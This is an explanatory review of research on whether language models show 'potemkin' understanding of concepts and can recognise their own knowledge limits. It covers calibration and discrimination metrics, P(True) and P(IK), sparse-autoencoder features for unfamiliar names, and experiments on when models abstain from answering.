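Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and used a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

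| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: judge whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate: write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate, for classification, looks the worst only because the researchers doubled it and not the other two. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance".

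The results varied widely between subjects and tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to construct an example in game theory, but less than a fifth of the time in the other subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but was wrong about 31% of the time when it judged whether Reddit posts showed those biases.

Neither result has to mean that the model lacked the concept. One game-theory task required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse. A person who understood the idea could easily get such a table wrong. For the Reddit posts, the "right" answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a man who worries about his secretive girlfriend is showing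 "naive cynicism".

A model might fail these tasks because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or no settled idea at all. To tell which, the researchers had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. The overall score, again doubled, was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering.

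These contradictions are also a problem for the formal definition, which assumes that each model has one interpretation f that always gives the same verdict on the same text. If a model writes a pair of words as a near-rhyme and then classifies the same pair as not being one, its answers don't identify a single f.

Another test began with questions from a standard exam collection. When a model answered one correctly, the model then wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had deliberately included an error. About 31% of the grades were wrong. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if their parents' grandfathers were brothers, then marked that answer as incorrect.

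Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, because a model may also approve wrong answers. But that assumes every disagreement comes from misunderstanding a concept. The models had instructions to accept only answers with completely correct reasoning, so overly strict grading would also raise the figure. Such grading might explain why DeepSeek-R1, another model that reasons at length, contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3 in the earlier test (2% against about 7%) but more in this one (25% against 19%).

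### Comparing models with people fairly

Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people make these mistakes. They only give examples of errors that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would not make. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions and typical problems and pass exams without deep understanding. Its author still guesses that people would do better than the models. The post understates the models' potemkin rates, because it halves all three when only the classification rate had been doubled.

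The researchers accept that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. They say that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had applied it a few times. They therefore tried longer keystone sets, which also required several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions correctly. The extra requirements improved results only modestly, but the standard was demanding, since a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

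A fair comparison also needs similar conditions. The psychologists who judged the Reddit posts saw a definition of the bias next to each question, but the question the paper quotes for models doesn't include one. A majority vote also doesn't show how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, and that rate would have been a useful standard for judging the models.

But a fair comparison with students doesn't always favour the models. They can memorise far more than any student, which supports the paper's main point about definitions, even if the error rates it reports are hard to interpret.

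### Which weaknesses last

Those error rates also come from old models, and many reported weaknesses don't last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

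The findings that no longer hold were mostly about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any when given the same prompts. The findings that still hold are mostly about preferences and judgement. For example, models that grade answers favour their own answers more strongly than before. Models have also become worse at choosing random numbers evenly, though people are bad at that too.

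Potemkin failures are most like the failures of ability, so the 2025 rates are probably too high for current models, but the tests would have to be rerun to show by how much. Even if the rates fell, the reason would be unclear, because developers can train a model on the examples that made a weakness well known, which removes the failure without necessarily improving the general ability.

Researchers still publish results from old models as findings about AI in general. Turner (2026), in a blog post about Queen and Zou's work, describes an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* in which doctoral students outperformed "generative AI", mainly because the AI did badly when it had to apply what the students had learned about experimental controls. Unlike the potemkin paper, that study compared AI with people, but the only model it tested was GPT-4o.

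Some weaknesses may come from the experiment rather than the model. *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* argues this about many supposedly fundamental limits, including the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. Queen and Zou found the effect weaker but still present in newer models. Their finding does not settle the argument, because they reran the original experiments and would have repeated any flaws in the design.

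### Getting easy questions right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 newer models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it succeeds consistently across the variants and repeated attempts.

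On a single attempt, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five models got a perfect score.

The difference between these scores illustrates the distinction between competence and performance. A fluent speaker may still garble a sentence when she is tired. Similarly, if a model lists the colours on the neon sign correctly three times and gets them wrong the fourth time, the mistake is a failure of performance, because the model has shown that it can do the task and is very unlikely to have put five colours in the right order by luck.

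Small error rates also add up, for people as well as AI systems. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

The definition of potemkin understanding describes people by the rules they hold, as if they never misapplied them, but the experiments count each wrong answer from a model as a sign that its rule is wrong. By that standard, hardly anyone would count as understanding haikus, because almost everyone miscounts syllables now and then.

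Still, if we could excuse any failure as a slip, no test could show that a system lacked an ability. We need evidence that a failure was a slip, such as the system succeeding on other attempts or when it has more time or clearer instructions.

Kelly and colleagues included a question in Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers judged that such a failure would seem absurd. The exam therefore doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Selecting questions for people in the same way would produce a collection of optical illusions and trick questions.

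Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found much worse visual failures on tasks such as counting tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. GPT-5.5 got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds of task.

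These failures are too consistent to be slips. The models could not do most of these tasks, at least in the form in which they received them. But they may have lacked a way to inspect the picture rather than an understanding of loops or numbers, just as a blind mathematician who understands both could not count the loops in a picture.

### Missing understanding or a different kind?

A failure is good evidence that a system lacks understanding if the failure persists through new wordings, repeated attempts and extra time, and if no sensible rule predicts the system's answers. The transformer trained on planetary orbits came close to meeting these conditions, since its answers about force fitted a different formula for each sample of solar systems.

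If a system has a different kind of understanding, its errors should follow a rule. Young children who say "goed" instead of "went" make a mistake that adults don't, but the mistake shows that they have learned how English forms the past tense.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports such errors in tasks with an invented word ending, "-qw". In one run, the model Qwen put the ending on every verb and used exactly two verbs in each sentence. In another, Llama also put it on nouns and adverbs, producing words such as "togetherqw", before it got stuck repeating itself. A model tended to follow one rule within a run but could follow a different one in the next. Because a model starts each run with no memory of the others, the fair comparison is with several people who each read the instructions once, rather than with one person who changes his mind.

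However, a system's errors suggest a different kind of understanding only if the rule behind them also gives right answers in a wide range of new cases. Someone who believes that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is consistent but wrong. Similarly, o3-mini nearly always agreed with itself, but that does not show that its examples were correct.

Many programming languages give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, an error no person would make. It happens because the computer stores fractions in binary, where 0.1 has no exact form. The error shows that the computer adds by a different method from ours, one that is reliable for almost every practical purpose. It does not show that the computer understands addition, because that depends on what else the computer can do.

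GPT-4o's failure to rhyme is harder to classify. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own words did not rhyme, so it had some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when choosing the words. We would expect this if separate mechanisms explain, write and judge rhymes, as in the "motley mix" that Beckmann and Queloz describe. But Mancoridis and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, so they could not test that explanation.

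## What is it to know one's own limits, and how is it measured?

GPT-4o chose words that did not rhyme, but it could tell afterwards that they didn't. The second claim about AI systems is that they have this ability in general and can distinguish what they know from what they don't.

Different limits call for different responses. A system that lacks a fact, such as who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, should say so or look it up. The question "What is the largest prime number?" has no answer, so looking it up won't help, and a system needs some mathematics to notice this. A task can also be beyond a system's ability, as counting tangled loops was for GPT-5.5. To recognise this in advance, a system would need to know something about its own visual skills rather than about loops.

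The hardest limit to deal with is a gap in knowledge that the system doesn't suspect. Someone who wrongly believes that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables feels no doubt when she writes one. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, six deliberately misleading questions about an invented world. Seventeen got all six wrong, and each time they chose to keep their answer and bet that it was right. Six questions are too few to show how common such gaps are, but a system that doesn't doubt a wrong answer can't use doubt to find the mistake.

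Uncertainty about the world is also different from uncertainty about one's own knowledge. A person might be 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads and 50% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but she could look up only the second. A model's probabilities can mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If a user asks for any European capital, a model might give "Paris" a probability of only 0.3 even though it knows dozens of capitals.

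Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning a product of smaller numbers, such as 15. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four without knowing what "composite" means.

### Monitoring and control

Metacognition involves managing one's own thinking as well as monitoring it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into two levels. Remembering and reasoning happen at the object level, and the meta-level contains a model of that activity. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, as when a student senses that she hasn't learned a word yet. Control carries instructions down to the object level, as when she decides to keep studying the word.

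Monitoring can be inaccurate and still guide behaviour. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would remember it. The students then recalled only 49% of the items, because they had relied on an inaccurate sense of what they had learned and stopped studying too early. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds like a telescope, as an imperfect instrument whose distortions researchers can measure.

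Animals can't report on their minds in words, so researchers watch what they choose. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Hampton showed rhesus macaques a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out. On some trials, a monkey could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. After longer delays, the monkeys' memory was worse and they declined more often. In another experiment, by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys placed a bet after answering and bet high more often when they were correct.

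*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews other possible explanations for these results. A monkey might learn that declining after long delays brings more reward, without sensing anything about its memory. It might also decline because no picture attracts it strongly. Researchers have tried to rule these out by switching to new tasks, withholding feedback, or asking for the bet after the test. The review reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor their own thinking. It remains hard to show that an animal knows it is uncertain, rather than merely being in a state of uncertainty that affects its behavior.

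The opt-out test suits language models well, and Kumaran and colleagues used a version of it when they let models abstain. The objections to the test also apply to language models. A model might decline questions about obscure awards because they look like questions that people can't answer, whether or not it has the answer.

In Cacioli's battery of tests, models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. Four Gemini models and one version of Qwen kept nearly everything, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though on most of the tests almost all of them were right. Cacioli describes the Gemini pattern as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model that did no monitoring would also keep everything, so we can't tell from these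 choices whether the Gemini models monitor their answers.

### Ten questions

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

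where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the last two terms are the average accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A score of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 on average.

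Suppose a system answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives its confidence as 70% every time. All ten answers fall into one bin, where the accuracy and the confidence are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones. All 21 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the score is 10.5 / 21 = 0.5. The system is perfectly calibrated just by stating its usual accuracy every time, but its confidence doesn't help find the three mistakes.

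Other systems with seven right answers could score quite differently:

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% in all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% in five, of which four are right; 60% in five, of which three are right | 0 | 0.62 |
| 100% in the seven right answers; 99% in the three wrong ones | 0.297 | 1 |

The last row uses an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). The system is extremely overconfident about its mistakes, but a user who knew how it assigned confidence could find every mistake by checking the answers marked 99%. A user who didn't know this would trust all ten answers. Good calibration makes a single confidence figure meaningful, and good discrimination helps a user decide which answers to check.

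### Allowing for ability

AUROC is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge because it depends partly on how good a system is at the task itself. Stronger evidence about a question helps the system both answer it and judge its answer. Psychologists correct for this by measuring both abilities on the same scale.

For example, Servajean and Servajean asked models whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The hit rate is how often a model answers yes when a "the" is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers yes when nothing is missing. Sensitivity to the difference is

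d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The researchers then use the confidence ratings to calculate meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings if it judged its confidence using all the available evidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, often called the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, so the confidence ratings did not reflect some of the evidence behind the answers.

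On this and two other two-choice tasks, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC rose and fell with d′ across tasks, while the ratios for GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not change significantly. Much of the variation in AUROC between tasks therefore seems to reflect differences in task ability rather than self-knowledge.

The method does not fit open-ended questions, where a model isn't choosing between two answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that applying the formula to such questions gives a ratio near 1 almost regardless of how the model behaves. Cacioli had published ratios of this kind and has now replaced them. A later revision corrected an automatic marking program that had missed 53% of one model's right answers. With the corrected marks, an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence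 weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another. *Metacognition in LLMs* relies on an earlier version when it reports that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in opposite orders.

### Getting confidence out of a model

Researchers have three main ways to get the confidence figures that go into these formulas.

Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as Kumaran and colleagues did with numbered options. On open-ended questions, the model splits the probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

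Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues gave models ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain" (a probability between 0.9 and 1). This method works with any chatbot, even if its developer doesn't reveal token probabilities.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words, and counting how often the answers agree. If a model gives Canberra as Australia's capital in eight of ten attempts, its confidence is 80%. The method's weakness is that a model with a firm false belief will give the same wrong answer every time.

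Researchers call a model faithfully calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches its internal confidence, whether or not its answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" in nine of ten attempts and says it is 90% sure, it is faithfully calibrated but wrong. If it says the capital is definitely Canberra but gives that answer in only half its attempts, it overstates its confidence even though the answer is right. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports that leading models largely fail at faithful calibration. They do better when the prompt tells them they have good metacognition, which suggests that part of the problem is how they express confidence.

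### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published their study a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They mostly tested base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated when choosing between lettered options, but both accuracy and calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". The models were worse at recognising that every option was wrong than at weighing the options against one another.

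The researchers then had the models judge their own answers:

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
2. A new prompt repeats the question with the model's answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of "(A)" is P(True).

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. It became much more useful when the prompt contained 20 worked examples, or when it also listed other answers the model had given to the question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then right much more often than the model's answers in general.

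P(True) is not clearly a form of self-knowledge. The model usually can't tell whether it or someone else produced the proposed answer, and Kadavath and colleagues say that P(True) addresses "a question about the world". They therefore also studied P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates before answering. Nelson and Narens note that people can also judge fairly accurately whether they will recall an answer, and can do so faster than they can recall it. Quiz contestants do this when they press the buzzer before they have thought of the answer.

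Models had to learn to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. The researchers collected 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an extra output and trained the model to predict what share of its answers would be right. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing code and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Its predictions were often badly calibrated outside trivia.

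P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to predict P(IK) only on questions without articles.

A model could do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for everyone, just as a teacher can predict that most students will miss a question without knowing anything about a particular student. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on questions that only B answered correctly. B's average was 48% on the questions that only B answered correctly and 41% on those that only A did. P(IK) therefore contained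 some information about the particular model, but not much.

Later work has made these findings look less general. Most people now use models that have had post-training, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that one such model was badly calibrated. A single adjustment that made all its probabilities less extreme largely corrected the problem, so the training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence more than it weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

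A model's confidence can still be unreliable after it checks its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a method like P(True) with the average probability of the answer's tokens. On one set of exam questions, self-checking reduced the ECE from 0.13 to between 0.06 and 0.08 for the small model Phi-2, depending on the prompt. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the ECE fell only from 0.38 to between 0.32 and 0.34, which is still very poor.

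### People and models

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, find that people and models behave similarly. Both tend to be overconfident, and in one comparison on the same tasks, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Models also interpret words such as "likely" much as people do.

People and AI models may also form confidence in similar ways. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people feel sure of an answer when the candidates that come to mind agree. Researchers measure something close to this in a model when they ask it the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. People also rely on fluency, or how easily an answer comes to them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* notes that this usually works but can create an illusion of being right.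 Cacioli describes a model's token probabilities as a measure of fluency too, and they could mislead in the same way, since a familiar falsehood is easy to produce.

*Metacognition in LLMs* describes a study by Cash and colleagues in which models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done. Steyvers and Peters also point out that people are thought to make a separate, second assessment of their own thinking, and suggest that models may not do this unless a prompt asks for it. That suggestion is less secure, because *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after a model's answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained, so the stated confidence reflected more than how probable the model's words had been.

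Even so, Steyvers and Peters report that a model's stated confidence tends to separate correct answers from incorrect ones less well than token probabilities do. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the same in both English and African languages, although in English the two measures were about equally well calibrated.

Models favour round numbers when they state their confidence. Cacioli cites a study by Dai in which more than 78% of stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. Many answers therefore have the same stated confidence, and when a right and a wrong answer tie, their scores can't be used to tell them apart. Dai found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better.

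Overconfidence makes ties more common because inflated confidences bunch up near the 100% limit. Without that limit, overstating every confidence by ten points would leave the order of a model's answers, and so its AUROC, unchanged. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when researchers just ask for a percentage. Steyvers and Peters suggest that post-training may contribute to this, because the people who rate models' replies tend to prefer ones that don't express doubt.

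The advantage of token probabilities also depends on the prompt that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured confidence in several ways for each answer that five open models gave on four sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities scored 0.76 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer, but only 0.57 after the bare question. This is probably because a chatbot given only a question tends to reply with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

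## Do models have an internal signal of what they do not know, and do they use it?

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to pick out answers that are likely to be wrong, even if nothing inside the model uses them that way. To show that a model uses a signal of what it doesn't know, researchers have to find something inside it that affects whether it answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

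The clearest case involves names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that, in all four categories, were active for known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

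One internal feature responded to known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active more often and the known-name feature less often.

These features affect what a model does. On 100 questions about unknown names, the smallest Gemma 2 chat model declined to answer almost every time when the researchers added the unknown-name vector to its activations. It declined much less often when they removed that direction from its weights. Adding the known-name vector reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Adding the unknown-name vector also reduced how strongly later parts of the network attend to a name when retrieving facts about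 it, even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which does not reliably refuse to answer, and then used them to control the chat model. They suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors they added were also about twice the size of the model's activations, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally affect the model's behavior.

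Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how its parts are connected:

1. When a user addresses the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which are also on by default when a name appears, strengthen them.
2. If the name is familiar, features for known names and known answers suppress both groups, and Claude answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it says basketball.
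3. If nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, Claude declines. It apologised when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays.

Without the assistant format, Claude simply continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

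The mechanism also explains one kind of made-up answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper. Without this intervention, it had declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

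So the signal depends more on whether the name is familiar than on whether the model can answer the question. This usually works, because a model has no facts about a name that wasn't in its training data. It fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact.

The account is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be strong to have much effect. In Gemma, the same signal had little influence on its answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, Gemma leaned towards "yes", and steering changed this answer only a little.

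Ferrando and colleagues found signs of a broader signal in another small Gemma chat model. The activity of one feature just before the model answered predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature responded to text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. But the researchers excluded every question the model declined, so it answered all the questions in this test despite any such signal.

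### Four phases with an option to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects when it declines to answer factual questions. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions under different instructions.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer and used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy more closely.

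In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o took it on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase, before it could abstain, predicted when it would do so. The researchers described this with a rule of the form

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T) / τ)),

where C is confidence, T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ measures how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. By this rule, it would abstain about 79% of the time when it was 50% confident and still about 29% of the time when it was 95% confident.

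A model might abstain because a question looks hard rather than because its confidence is low. The researchers therefore included each question's difficulty, how closely it matched text on Wikipedia, and its topic and wording in their analysis. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these on whether the model abstained.

The third phase tested cause and effect by steering Gemma. The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and compared 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which it only slightly preferred it. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "confidence" vector, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations while it answered 500 other questions.

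Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering was gentler than for Gemma 2, since the added vector was never more than 6% of the size of the activations.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But when it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, although the instruction was to answer at any threshold up to 80%. DeepSeek followed the instruction much more closely, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 76%.

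Gemma mostly ignored the original wording and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore show how confidence affects abstention in models that can be induced to abstain, not in models generally.

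### How well did the models choose?

A model that knew its limits would abstain mainly on questions it was going to get wrong. The benefit was small for most of these models:

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share of questions it declined | Accuracy on the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
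| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

The last column follows from the counts of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper gives higher figures, 60.5% and 73.1%, which do not match those counts.

GPT-4o got about 637 questions right when it had to answer them all, and 300 when it could abstain. It would therefore probably have got roughly 337 of the 566 questions it declined right, or 60%. It was right on 69% of those it answered, so its choices only weakly separated the questions it could get right from those it couldn't.

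Part of the problem was that GPT-4o's token probabilities were a useful but far from perfect signal on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.75. The model also used this signal poorly. If its confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions it was most confident about would have given roughly 82% accuracy. This estimate is rough, but the gap between 69% and 82% is large.

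These figures are evidence against the claim that GPT-4o could tell what it knew. They are still consistent with the claim that confidence affects whether a model abstains, since even an inaccurate sense of what one knows can guide behaviour.

Every question in the experiment had a correct answer among its options, although the prompt warned that some might not. This makes the link with confidence somewhat more convincing, because the models could not have been picking out questions with a visible flaw. But a model that chose the fifth option may have been judging that the right answer was missing, rather than that it didn't know the answer. The experiment also cannot show whether models recognise questions that have no right option. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical uncertainty, tested this by removing the correct option. GPT-4o abstained more than any other model tested,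 but only 38.2% of the time. The questions and prompts were different, so the two experiments' rates are not directly comparable, but GPT-4o does not always abstain when it should.

### What did the steering change?

The main weakness of the third phase is how the researchers built the vector. They chose the two groups of questions by subtracting Gemma's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer, so the vector may partly represent how attractive abstaining was. Adding the vector could then make Gemma abstain less simply by making that option less attractive, whatever Gemma's sense of what it knows.

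The same problem affects the finding that 67.1% of the steering effect passed through confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured the change in confidence as a shift of probability from the abstain option to the best real answer. But Gemma always printed the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than any other. A shift of probability away from that option is nearly the same thing as abstaining less, so it can't be strong evidence of why Gemma abstained less.

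The steering experiment still shows that a small change along one direction related to confidence has a large effect on abstention. Gemma had answered all 50 questions used to build the vector, so the vector did not simply contrast answering with abstaining. Gemma's average confidence also differed greatly between the two groups, at 0.64 and 0.29. But the experiment doesn't show that the direction represents confidence alone. A vector built from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, would have avoided much of this problem.

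Stated confidence gives some evidence that the models used more than the probabilities of the answers when deciding whether to abstain. In all four models, it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. Whatever the models drew on to rate their confidence therefore also seems to have affected whether they abstained. This is surprising because stated confidence was barely related to whether the answers were right, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60.

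Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. The activations contained information about both kinds of confidence. They also helped predict later abstention even after the researchers controlled for both, so they contained further information, which the researchers have not identified. It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right, because a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it added to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

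*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar separation in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The direction in its activations that best predicted whether it would commit to an answer was almost unrelated to the direction that predicted whether the answer was correct. Steering with the part of stated confidence unrelated to token probabilities still changed how often the model abstained, mainly by making it abstain more. So the signal that controls abstention may be closer to readiness to commit than to an estimate of whether the answer is right. In people the two usually go together, though people can also be decisive and wrong.

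### Delegating to a teammate

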